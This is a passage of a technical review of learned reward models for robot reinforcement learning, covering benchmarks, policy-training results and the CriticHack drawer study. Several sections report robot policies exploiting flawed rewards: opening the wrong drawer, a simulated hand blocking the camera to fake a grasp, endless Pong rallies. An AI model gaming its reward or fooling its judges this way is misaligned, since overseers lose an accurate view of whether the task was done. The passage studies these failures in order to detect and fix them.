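| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's improvement over the starting policy is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between RoboReward and the human rewards could be due to chance in either task, although it is in the same direction in both.

The saving in human work was modest. Practice lasted 6,000 steps and each attempt took at most 70, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts per task. Judging them takes a few minutes in total, and somebody still has to reset the scene. A general reward model saves more work when many robots practise many tasks, or when somebody wants to score a large archive of old recordings.

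Lee and colleagues conclude that lower error on the benchmark predicts better policies. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the policies trained with it. The two reward models they tried on the real arm also fit this pattern.

Other tests have been less favourable to RoboReward. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, used RoboReward 8B to train a policy in simulation, and its success rate fell from 55.6% to 53.4%. However, they used the model to give a score every ten steps, although Lee and colleagues had designed it to score complete attempts. In *CriticHack*, the robot moved the wrong object more often as its RoboReward score rose.

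### Progress scores or yes-or-no answers

Lee and colleagues chose RoboReward's 1-to-5 score based on an experiment. They fine-tuned the same VLM to predict three kinds of reward for three simulated tasks: success or failure, progress as a continuous number, and progress in five levels. They then trained policies with each. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, but the learned success-or-failure reward worked much less well.

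The weakness of the learned yes-or-no reward must come from the model's mistakes. Sparsity is the usual argument for using progress scores instead, but it can't be the main explanation here, because the true success signal was just as sparse and worked best.

One likely reason is that mistakes near the goal cause larger errors in a yes-or-no reward. Suppose a mug ends up touching the edge of the coaster. If a success classifier wrongly accepts this, the near miss gets the same full reward as a real success. A five-level model that gives it a 4 still ranks it below a real success. If the model's score varies between 4 and 5, the error is only a quarter of the scale.

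This limits the case for plain success classifiers. HIL-SERL trained excellent policies with them, but each classifier covered one small scene, and people had deliberately recorded near misses for it. A model for all tasks can't separate success from failure as precisely, so a graded score is safer. The experiment had the advantage of exact progress labels from the simulator, which real robots lack.

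Wu and colleagues provide a second comparison. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-VL 8B to estimate progress, to decide whether the task is complete, and to pick which of two frames is closer to the goal. Each copy then supplied the reward for a policy in simulation that started at 55.6%:

| Reward | Original VLM | Fine-tuned VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Task complete, yes or no | 57.6% | 57.0% |
| Progress | 54.4% | 58.9% |
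| Which frame is closer to the goal | 53.3% | 56.6% |

The simulator's own reward led to 60.7%, and the sum of the three learned rewards led to only 55.3%. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated evaluations, and only one policy was trained for each reward, so the ranking is uncertain.

The reward models themselves differed more clearly. Fine-tuning hardly changed the accuracy of the yes-or-no model (69.2% before, 69.4% after). On recordings of the starting policy, the progress score separated good states from bad ones better than the yes-or-no model did (0.87 against 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Wu and colleagues labelled each frame only by its position in the video, and most videos showed successful attempts. The yes-or-no model's training data therefore included many unfinished attempts, but few that had gone wrong.

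Fine-tuning mattered more on real robots. Wu and colleagues used progress scores to select which of its attempts a policy should imitate. With scores from the fine-tuned model, success rates rose on all four tasks, for example from 46.7% to 61.7% for opening a drawer. With scores from the original VLM, they rose on two tasks and fell on the other two, dropping to 18.3% for the drawer.

### Robometer: comparing attempts with each other

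Most progress models learn from successful demonstrations. If a demonstration has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so progress rises steadily from 0 to 1. This doesn't work for failed attempts, in which progress can rise and fall.

Robometer, released in March 2026, therefore also learns from comparisons. During training, the model receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. It gives three outputs: the progress at each frame of the first video, the probability of success at each of those frames, and which video does the task better. The total training error is

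L = L(progress) + L(success) + L(comparison)

Failed attempts can contribute to the last term without a progress label, because the model only has to learn that a successful attempt at the same task is better. Liang and colleagues create the pairs in three ways:

- **Different quality:** two attempts at the same task, one better than the other.
- **Different tasks:** one video that fits the instruction and one that shows another task. The wrong task gets a progress of 0 throughout.
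- **Rewinding:** a successful video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

The training collection, RBM-1M, contains about 1.06 million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. It includes RoboReward's training examples and many failed attempts. Nobody had to compare videos, but people did have to correct the endings because operators often keep recording after the task is done. The team watched ten videos from each source to estimate when the task usually ends, which took about two minutes per source.

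To test the idea, Liang and colleagues trained versions with parts removed. One measure is how well the score follows time within a successful video. Another is how well it ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts:

ranking score = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

| Training | Follows time, simulation | Ranking, simulation | Ranking, real robots |
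|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Both, with failed attempts added | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Comparisons helped even when the training data contained no real failures, and adding failures helped further. On the same real-robot videos, RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 and RoboReward 8B 0.47. A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data reached 0.55, so much of Robometer's lead comes from its larger training collection. That version also had a lower error on RoboRewardBench than RoboReward 4B, which is the same size (0.75 versus 0.845).

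Robometer no longer scores highest on its own ranking measure. On nearly the same videos, Leng and colleagues report scores of 0.72 for Flora and 0.82 for GPT-6 Astra. But price matters when a model has to score every step of practice. They estimate that GPT-6 Astra costs about 125 times as much as Flora for a different task, describing what happens in robot videos.

### Robometer's training recipe

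To train a policy, Liang and colleagues combine a fixed cost per step with the predicted progress p, which lies between 0 and 1:

reward = −1 + p at every step before success

reward = p at the step where the model detects success

An attempt ends when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6, or after 240 steps.

The fixed penalty per step prevents the hovering that Popov and colleagues had to guard against in the Lego task. Suppose the robot holds a bowl just above the table, and the model predicts a progress of 0.9. If progress were the only reward, holding the bowl there for 200 more steps would earn 180 points, far more than putting it down. With the penalty, waiting that long loses 0.1 points per step, or 20 in total. Putting the bowl down within five steps loses at most about half a point and then earns nearly one.

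This makes the success signal the most important part of the recipe, since only that signal stops the losses. The policy therefore gains as much from a false positive as from a real success.

Liang and colleagues tested the recipe on a real arm controlled by π0, a pretrained policy, again using DSRL to steer it. The first task was to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The second had two stages, putting toy corn into a pot and then putting on the lid. The penalty per step was 2 instead of 1 during the first stage, so the robot was always better off reaching the second. A person only had to reset the scene.

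| Reward model | Bowl on table | Corn in pot, then lid |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 20% | 20% |
| RoboReward 4B | 55% | 20% |
| Robometer | 85% | 70% |

Practice took 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes for the bowl task. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the lead over RoboReward on the bowl task could be chance, but the lead on the two-stage task is too large to be chance.

False positives explain most of the difference. While the robot practised with the bowl, RoboReward gave the top score to 45 failures and only 6 successes. Many of these failures involved the wrong object. Robometer detected 18 successes, all of them real. In the two-stage task, the robot often dropped the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often scored this as a success, which let the robot move on to the lid.

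The comparison may understate what RoboReward can do. Liang and colleagues used the 4B model because it ranked attempts slightly better than the 8B model in their tests. They also used it to produce a score at every step, while Lee and colleagues had used the 8B model only at the end of each attempt.

Robometer also makes mistakes. In a separate test of failure detection, it flagged 77% of failed attempts but also 30% of successful ones. It has no information about contact forces, so it can't detect a weak grip until the object slips. Its training to recognize success leaves out the frames just before completion because they are hard to label, but these frames show the near misses that a policy is most likely to reach.

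Other groups now use Robometer as a ready-made reward. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) treats Robometer's judgments as an upper limit on what other reward models might achieve. The paper also stresses that a reward model must give few false positives but still recognise enough successes for the policy to learn from.

### RoboJev: a detector without a progress score

RoboJev, released in October 2026, does only what Du and colleagues set out to do in 2023. It takes an instruction, ten frames of an attempt and the last frame from any other cameras, and returns the probability that the task was done at the end. Chen fine-tuned a general VLM with 27 billion parameters on 52,598 recordings. The model has to complete the answer with "true" or "false", and its internal scores z for the two words become a probability:

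P(success) = exp(z_true / T) / (exp(z_true / T) + exp(z_false / T))

Here T is a constant, set to 0.9, that adjusts how confident the probabilities are.

Chen tested RoboJev on 268 attempts by an SO-101, an arm that was also in the training data, and on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that were not. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%:

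| Model | Familiar arm | Unfamiliar laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The same VLM before fine-tuning on robots | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with four frames | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Robometer | 67.7% | 59.8% |

Fine-tuning helped with the familiar arm but not with unfamiliar laboratories. For a new robot, a general VLM might work just as well. Robometer's low figures come partly from the fixed threshold of 0.5. It was much better at ranking successes above failures, scoring 0.82, where guessing scores 0.5 and RoboJev scores 0.89.

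An accuracy of 78% is low for a reward. If the errors were evenly divided and a policy succeeded in 20% of attempts, more than half of the attempts that RoboJev accepted would be failures. In unfamiliar laboratories its probabilities tended to be too low, so more of the errors may be rejected successes, which do less harm. Chen hasn't tested RoboJev in policy training, and warns that a policy could exploit its errors or that attempts could end too early.

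RoboJev is cheap enough to label large archives. It takes about a quarter of a second per attempt on one graphics card, and the computing costs about 19 cents per 1,000 attempts. However, for 65 of a further 200 videos from the robotics community, a person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. Chen left these out when calculating accuracy.

### What the different tests measure

Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that tests of reward models measure different things, so a good result on one says little about the others. Applied to the models here, their distinctions look like this:

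| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error against human scores | The score has about the right size | Whether the errors are mostly false positives |
| Following time in successful videos | The score rises as the task advances | Whether it falls when something goes wrong |
| Ranking attempts | Better attempts get higher scores | Whether a particular attempt succeeded |
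| Same video, wrong instruction | The score depends on the task | Whether the model recognises clumsy attempts at the right task |
| Training a policy | The reward was useful in that set-up | Whether the score measures progress faithfully |

The version of Robometer trained only on progress followed time almost perfectly in simulation (second row, 0.96) but was much worse at ranking attempts (third row), especially on real robots (0.31). A low average error (first row) can also be misleading. RoboReward 4B was less than one level off on average, but most of the attempts it gave full marks during practice were failures.

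A model can be good at judging a whole attempt without being able to identify where it went wrong. GPT-6 Astra had the best ranking score in the tests by Leng and colleagues and the second-lowest error on RoboRewardBench. They also asked the models to label every half-second of 40 recordings of two-armed robots as normal, poor or a failure. GPT-6 Astra found none of the moments of failure. Flora found 53.3% of them, but also labelled about 11% of the normal moments as failures.

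Policy training is the most direct test of a reward, but Zhang and colleagues note that its result also depends on exploration, the policy's design and how the scene is reset. In simulation, Wu and colleagues raised success by only 1.8 points with Robometer, from 55.6% to 57.4%. The simulator's exact reward added only about five points, so even a perfect reward model would have looked weak there. Liang and colleagues had raised success by 50 to 65 points with Robometer on a real arm, using a different starting policy and learning algorithm.

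## When the reward model is satisfied and the task is not done: the drawer experiment

A learned reward can rise throughout training while the robot never completes the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated arm that had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, the team asked Qwen3-VL, the VLM underlying both RoboReward and Robometer, whether the task was done, and each "yes" earned the robot a reward. The policy learned to collect more and more of these rewards, but it never put the nut on the peg in any of five training runs.

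The VLM often marked attempts as successful too early, for example while the robot was still picking up the object, and it was more likely to reward an unfinished attempt than a finished one. Among clips from recordings of correct demonstrations, it accepted 5.3% of those that stopped before the nut was on the peg, but only 0.6% of those that stopped afterwards.

### Rewriting the instruction

The team's remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and searches for a better way to word the question. It starts from a few demonstrations (three per task in simulation, ten on a real robot) with labels that show when the task was done. A program cuts each demonstration off after every step, so a demonstration of 100 steps gives 100 clips, most of them unfinished. A second VLM then receives the current instruction, its error rates and five misjudged clips, and writes a new instruction. The system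 keeps the new version if it raises

score = TNR + 0.01 · TPR

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the VLM rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small weight on TPR makes false positives far more costly than missed successes. An instruction that accepts every finished clip but also 2% of the unfinished ones scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. An instruction that rejects everything scores 1.00, although no policy could learn from it. Because the search can get stuck on such an instruction, the team runs it ten times from different starting points and keeps the best result.

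| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its place | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

These figures come from the same demonstrations that the search used, so they probably overstate how good the new instructions are. The policies are a better test. On four simulated tasks, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40%. When a real arm had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original wording, and about the same as with a hand-written test of the hand's position.

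Some of the new instructions are odd. The one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot to be visible near the spout. Two of the three instructions found for closing a box require the box to be off the table. These conditions matched the simulated images well enough for the policies to learn, but Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction could overfit if the scene later looks different. The clips also cover only one kind of failure, a correct attempt that isn't finished yet. No demonstration shows the robot picking up the wrong object, so the search doesn't favor instructions that rule this out.

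### A grasp that fooled people

Human judges can make the same kind of mistake. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's comparisons of short clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

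Asking more questions during training would not have fixed the false grasp, because a person judging it from the same camera angle would probably make the same mistake again. The judge needs a better view, which is also why MT-Opt gave its success detector three cameras. More questions do help when the learned reward is merely incomplete and anyone watching can see what is missing. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

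### Opening the wrong drawer

Someone who measured true success would have noticed both the missing nut and the false grasp. *CriticHack*, from October 2026, describes a failure that people can miss even when they measure true success, because true success rises during training.

A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. The team counted a wrong-drawer opening if the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. The starting policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

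The team then trained this policy with several different rewards, using 5,040 attempts per training run. In the main comparison, the reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the attempt. A control group received the true signal from the simulator, which was how far the middle drawer had opened as a fraction of 54 mm. The table shows the changes over 512 test attempts per policy, in percentage points:

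| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer openings rose in every run with a learned reward. They also rose slightly under the true signal, but that rise is well within the margin of error. Three more runs with Robometer and three more with the true signal gave similar results. Over all eight runs, training with Robometer led to 8.3 points more wrong-drawer openings and 4.5 points less success than training with the true signal.

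The recipe in the second row, which Liang and colleagues used on their real arm, gives a penalty at every step until Robometer detects success. In a separate set of drawer attempts, this detector reported success for 89% of wrong-drawer openings but only 73% of real successes. It also did so earlier for wrong-drawer openings, at step 236 of 300 on average compared with step 295 for real successes, so opening the wrong drawer was the quicker way to end the penalties.

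The definition of a wrong-drawer opening leaves out successful attempts in which the robot also pulled the upper drawer. When the team counted those too, the share of attempts that disturbed the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with the true signal.

The team also tested the policies on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Each condition had 120 trials, divided among three trained policies where there was training:

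| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer openings is larger than chance would explain, although its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points. All three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three trained with the true signal. The increases in success on the real arm are less certain, because 120 trials are too few to measure them well.

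### Why both usual checks pass

Before using a reward model, people usually check that it scores successes above failures. During training, they check that the policy succeeds more often. Robometer passed both checks in the drawer task.

A common measure for the first check is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 for guessing). Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, but it was only 0.539, barely better than guessing, when the team compared successes only with attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

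The overall figure is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer openings and 352 were other failures, in which the robot mostly achieved little. Robometer separated successes from these other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-drawer opening had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

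This nearly happened with another starting policy, which had already been trained with learned rewards. Across the attempts from that part of the study, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but wrong-drawer openings scored higher on average than successes (0.70 against 0.65) and received 13 of the 16 highest scores.

To find the cause, the team rescored stored recordings with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", nearly all scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, so Robometer does use the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward 8B made the same mistake. Both models respond to the kind of task but don't reliably connect "middle" or "top" to the right drawer.

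The second check passes because training turns ordinary failures into both successes and wrong-drawer openings. For the other starting policy, the team compared 2,560 pairs of attempts before and after training. After training, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer openings. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer openings, and 50 wrong-drawer openings became successes.

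### How training reweights outcomes

*CriticHack* explains the result with a known formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Such training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r] is the average learned reward. The KL divergence measures how far the behaviour of the new policy π has moved from that of the starting policy π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving.

Suppose that each outcome c has a single reward r(c), a starting share p₀(c) and a new share p(c). Training then maximises

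Σ p(c) · r(c) − β · Σ p(c) · log(p(c) / p₀(c))

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another brings no gain. This means that r(c) − β · log(p(c) / p₀(c)) must be the same for every outcome, which gives

p(c) = p₀(c) · e^(r(c)/β) / Z

where Z makes the shares add up to 1. Training multiplies each outcome's share by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer openings and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. With 1/β = 2, the formula gives:

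| Outcome | Starting share | Score | e^(2r) | Share × factor | Predicted share | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% | 27.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% | 47.6% |

The close match is partly due to the choice of 1/β. Giving each outcome one fixed score is also a simplification, since two attempts with the same outcome can score very differently. In its own calculation, the team reweighted each of the 512 attempts and set β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer openings, while the eight training runs gave 10.0 and 10.2. The prediction for wrong-drawer openings was too low, perhaps because reweighting can only make existing behaviour more or less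 common, while training also creates new behaviour.

When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and the formula becomes approximately

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (r(c) − r̄) / β]

where r̄ is the average reward over all attempts. Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above r̄. Wrong-drawer openings don't have to score higher than successes. They only have to beat an average of 0.32, which is low because most of the starting policy's attempts achieve so little. Stopping the training early would limit the damage but also the improvement, because both outcomes grow from the start.

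Strong optimisation pushes a policy towards whichever outcome has the highest individual scores. The team also tested a simpler policy that could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each producing different robot behaviour. In two runs with Robometer and the GRPO algorithm, the policy settled on the highest-scoring sequences. Wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts in the first run and from 14 to 53 in the second. Successes fell from 12 to 4 in the first and from 10 to 4 in the second, so here the success rate would have revealed the problem.

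### Predicting where it will happen

Because a correct prediction is more convincing than an explanation that fits past results, the team made predictions for a second task before training any policies. A simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube beside it as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when the cubes changed places, it usually stacked the other one.

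In this task, a decoy stack mainly replaces a correct stack, so the team compared the scores of those two outcomes instead of measuring decoy stacks against the overall average. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave a higher score to the cube taken from the second position, whichever cube it was. The team therefore predicted that training would increase decoy stacks only if the decoy was in that position.

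| Position of the target | Decoy | Prediction | Decoy stacks before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nearly red | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | nearly red | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | nearly red or blue | no increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the placement where decoy stacks rose to 69%, training with the true signal eliminated them. In the other two placements, policies trained with Robometer succeeded in 88% and 84% of attempts, so the same reward model worked well after the two cubes simply swapped places.

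The third row shows that more varied training scenes can help. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. Because the policy had the same position preference with both decoys, training on the blue one also stopped it from stacking the nearly red one.

But the predictions depended on choosing the right comparison. In the second placement, decoy stacks scored about 0.52 and the average attempt 0.34, so the rule for the drawer task would have wrongly predicted an increase. Anyone applying the method to a new task has to work out which outcomes replace each other, which may not be obvious before training.

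### A check before training

The rule leads to a check that doesn't require training a policy:

1. Run the starting policy.
2. Label each attempt as a success, an action on the wrong object or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object attempts with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

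This took 120 to 512 attempts in the team's studies, while one training run took 5,040. A simulator can label the attempts, or a person can label them by watching the videos. The check gave the right answer in all nine studies where the team trained the whole policy, and in seven of them the team made the prediction before training. The check would also have given a warning from the real arm's videos, where wrong-drawer openings before training scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts together.

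The check covers only failures that the starting policy already produces and that somebody has thought to label. If the arm has never blocked the camera, there is no such attempt to score, but the policy may still learn to block it later. VICE-RAQ asks a person about the highest-scoring images during training, which can catch failures that the check misses.

### Putting the other drawer back

To fix the reward, the team stopped rewarding the robot for moving objects the instruction doesn't name. After each attempt, a program returns those objects to their starting positions in a copy of the simulated scene, renders the eight images again and gives them to the same Robometer model. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position, so the attempt no longer looks successful. The average score for opening the wrong drawer fell from 0.61 to 0.19,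 below the new overall average of 0.27.

Training with the re-rendered images raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9, almost the same as with the true signal. In the stacking placement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, decoy stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the new drawer policies succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies, but they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the originals.

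Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from restoring the objects. Two simpler repairs failed:

- Giving no reward if any other object had moved more than 1 mm lowered success from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so nearly all of them lost their reward.
- Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" ranked wrong-drawer openings above successes, because Robometer doesn't reliably distinguish the two instructions.

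Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects. A robot that practises only in the real world therefore can't use it, though a policy trained this way in simulation can later run on a real arm, as it did here. In the drawer task, the simulator could also have measured success directly, so re-rendering would be more useful for goals that are hard to write as a formula.

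A small success classifier worked too. The team trained one for the drawer task on 384 labelled attempts, including attempts by policies that had learned from flawed rewards. Starting from the policy that had already been trained with learned rewards, they compared this classifier with Robometer and with the product of the two scores:

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
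| Classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Adding Robometer to the classifier made no measurable improvement. For this one task, a few hundred well-chosen examples were more useful than a reward model trained on a million recordings, but someone would have to label new examples for the next task.

Large reward models can also learn from more failures. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on about 11,000 recordings from RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections. Robometer's ranking score rose from 0.44 to 0.80, while the underlying VLM reached only 0.10 after the same training. *CriticHack* recommends adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. Robometer's training already pairs instructions with videos of other tasks, but many of those videos probably show different scenes, so the model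 can reject them without identifying which drawer the instruction refers to.

### Low error and good policies

A low average error in a learned reward doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on it will have low regret. Regret is the difference between the true reward the best policy would earn and the true reward the trained policy earns. This is the conclusion of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which *CriticHack* cites.

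Simple arithmetic shows when a low error would be enough. Suppose a policy can choose freely among several outcomes, and the rarest of them makes up a share d of the test data. Let ε be the average error of the learned reward on that data. The policy prefers a bad outcome to the best one only if the errors on the two together are at least as large as the true difference between them. Since each outcome makes up at least a share d of the data, these two errors can't add up to more than ε/d, so

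regret ≤ ε / d

If there are 100 equally common outcomes, d is 0.01. An average error of 0.001 then limits the regret to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An average error of 0.01 allows a regret of 1, so the policy could fail every time. If an outcome is missing from the test data, d is 0 and there is no guarantee. A robot arm can produce a huge number of outcomes, so a test set will rarely cover them all.

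More accurate reward models still tend to train better policies. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and policy success in three simulated tasks. They compared an untrained VLM with versions of a reward model saved at different stages of training, so the differences in quality were probably large. Liang and colleagues found a similar result when they trained policies on two unfamiliar simulated tasks with different versions of Robometer. Policies learned fastest with the full version, which also ranked attempts best, and they needed a quarter to a half as many attempts as with a sparse reward.

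These experiments measured how often the policies succeeded and did not count particular kinds of failure, so their results are compatible with the drawer experiment, where learned rewards also raised success. Robometer ranks attempts more accurately than RoboReward 8B in tests by Liang and colleagues. It also raised success more in the drawer experiment, by 10.2 points against 5.9, although with so few runs this difference could be chance. But wrong-drawer openings rose by about 11 points with both models.

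## Giving the task in words to a trained policy: π*0.6

After the drawer experiment, a critic of learned rewards could say that the effort should go into the policy instead. If a robot does what people tell it, they can convey a goal by stating it, without a reward, a classifier or a photograph.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) make this a serious objection. In July 2023, Google announced RT-2, a language model that also took images as input and had learned to output robot actions directly. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the journalist Lee (2026) compares RT-2's importance to that of GPT-3, the first language model that could do many kinds of tasks without training for each one.

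### How an instruction becomes a goal

A VLA learns from recordings of robots, each with a description of the task. Training maximises the average of

log π(next movements | recent observations, C)

where C is the prompt, which in earlier models was just a short instruction. The network learns to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, given the camera images and the words. No term in this formula measures success. The goal comes from the demonstrators, who did open the fridge when the label said "open the fridge door", so a robot that moves as they did should open it too. If the new task is similar enough to the recorded ones, its cost c is one sentence.

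*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about 5 billion parameters from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its prompt can also name the next step and include a picture of how the scene should look once that step is done. A second model generates this goal image from the current camera view and the name of the step, so the user doesn't have to take one. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, but a picture can show it.

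### How well policies follow new instructions

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. It also folded a T-shirt with a type of robot for which the training data included no laundry tasks, about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with that robot. A person first had to talk it through the steps of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team could then use this coaching to train a second policy to give the instructions instead.

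They also say that earlier VLAs couldn't do new tasks, and often struggled even with instructions from their own training data unless they were fine-tuned for the task. This agrees with Xu and Wu's tests, in which π0.5 failed most attempts even with fully detailed instructions.

Other recent models have also improved quickly but unevenly. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, raised success rates over an earlier model from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the model also helped a humanoid robot sort car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but Google had not disclosed the number of trials.

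*星海图新一代具身基础模型G0.7* (杨, 2026) reports that G0.7, a model that the Chinese company Galaxea released in the same month, succeeded in 39 of 75 trials on real robots without training for the specific tasks. G0.7 can also take a video of a person as part of its prompt. In one test, the video showed which of seven objects to pick up and which of three boxes to put it in, so a random guess would be right about 5% of the time. G0.7 succeeded in 66.7% of trials under conditions unlike those in training.

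One sentence is therefore often enough to get a robot to attempt a new task, but rarely enough for it to do the task reliably. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), companies that use its models still upload their own data and fine-tune a model for each application.

### Why imitation falls short

Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), an article about an earlier model, explains the problem. A small mistake, such as a slightly misplaced gripper, puts the robot in a situation that the demonstrations don't cover. The robot is then more likely to make a bigger mistake, and the errors compound. Long tasks are hard even without this effect. If making an espresso took seven stages and each succeeded 95% of the time, only 70% of attempts would succeed.

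The robot's own attempts contain the missing situations, but a policy that copied all of them would learn to repeat its mistakes. A reward is needed to separate the good attempts from the bad ones.

Judgments of this kind are already part of π0.7's training. The model learns from failed attempts as well as good ones, so people rate the quality of attempts from 1 to 5 and mark the segments that contain mistakes. When the robot runs, its prompt specifies high quality and no mistakes. Some of the training data came from policies improved through reinforcement learning. π0.7 therefore benefits from earlier rewards when it makes espresso as well as specialised models that learned from rewards, even though the user doesn't have to supply any.

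### One reward for every task

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence trained those specialised models. Their method, RECAP, uses the same reward for folding laundry as for making coffee:

- 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded
- −C at the last step if it failed, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the formula determines the rest of the reward. The penalty per step encourages speed, much as in Robometer's training recipe.

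A second network, the value function V, takes the camera images and the instruction and predicts the total reward from that moment to the end of the attempt. In a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps left. The network first learned from the same tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations as the policy, then from the robot's labelled attempts at each task. (The team scales its output to between −1 and 0, but whole steps are easier to follow here.)

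The value function shows whether the robot's actions turned out better than expected. This difference is called the advantage:

A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now)

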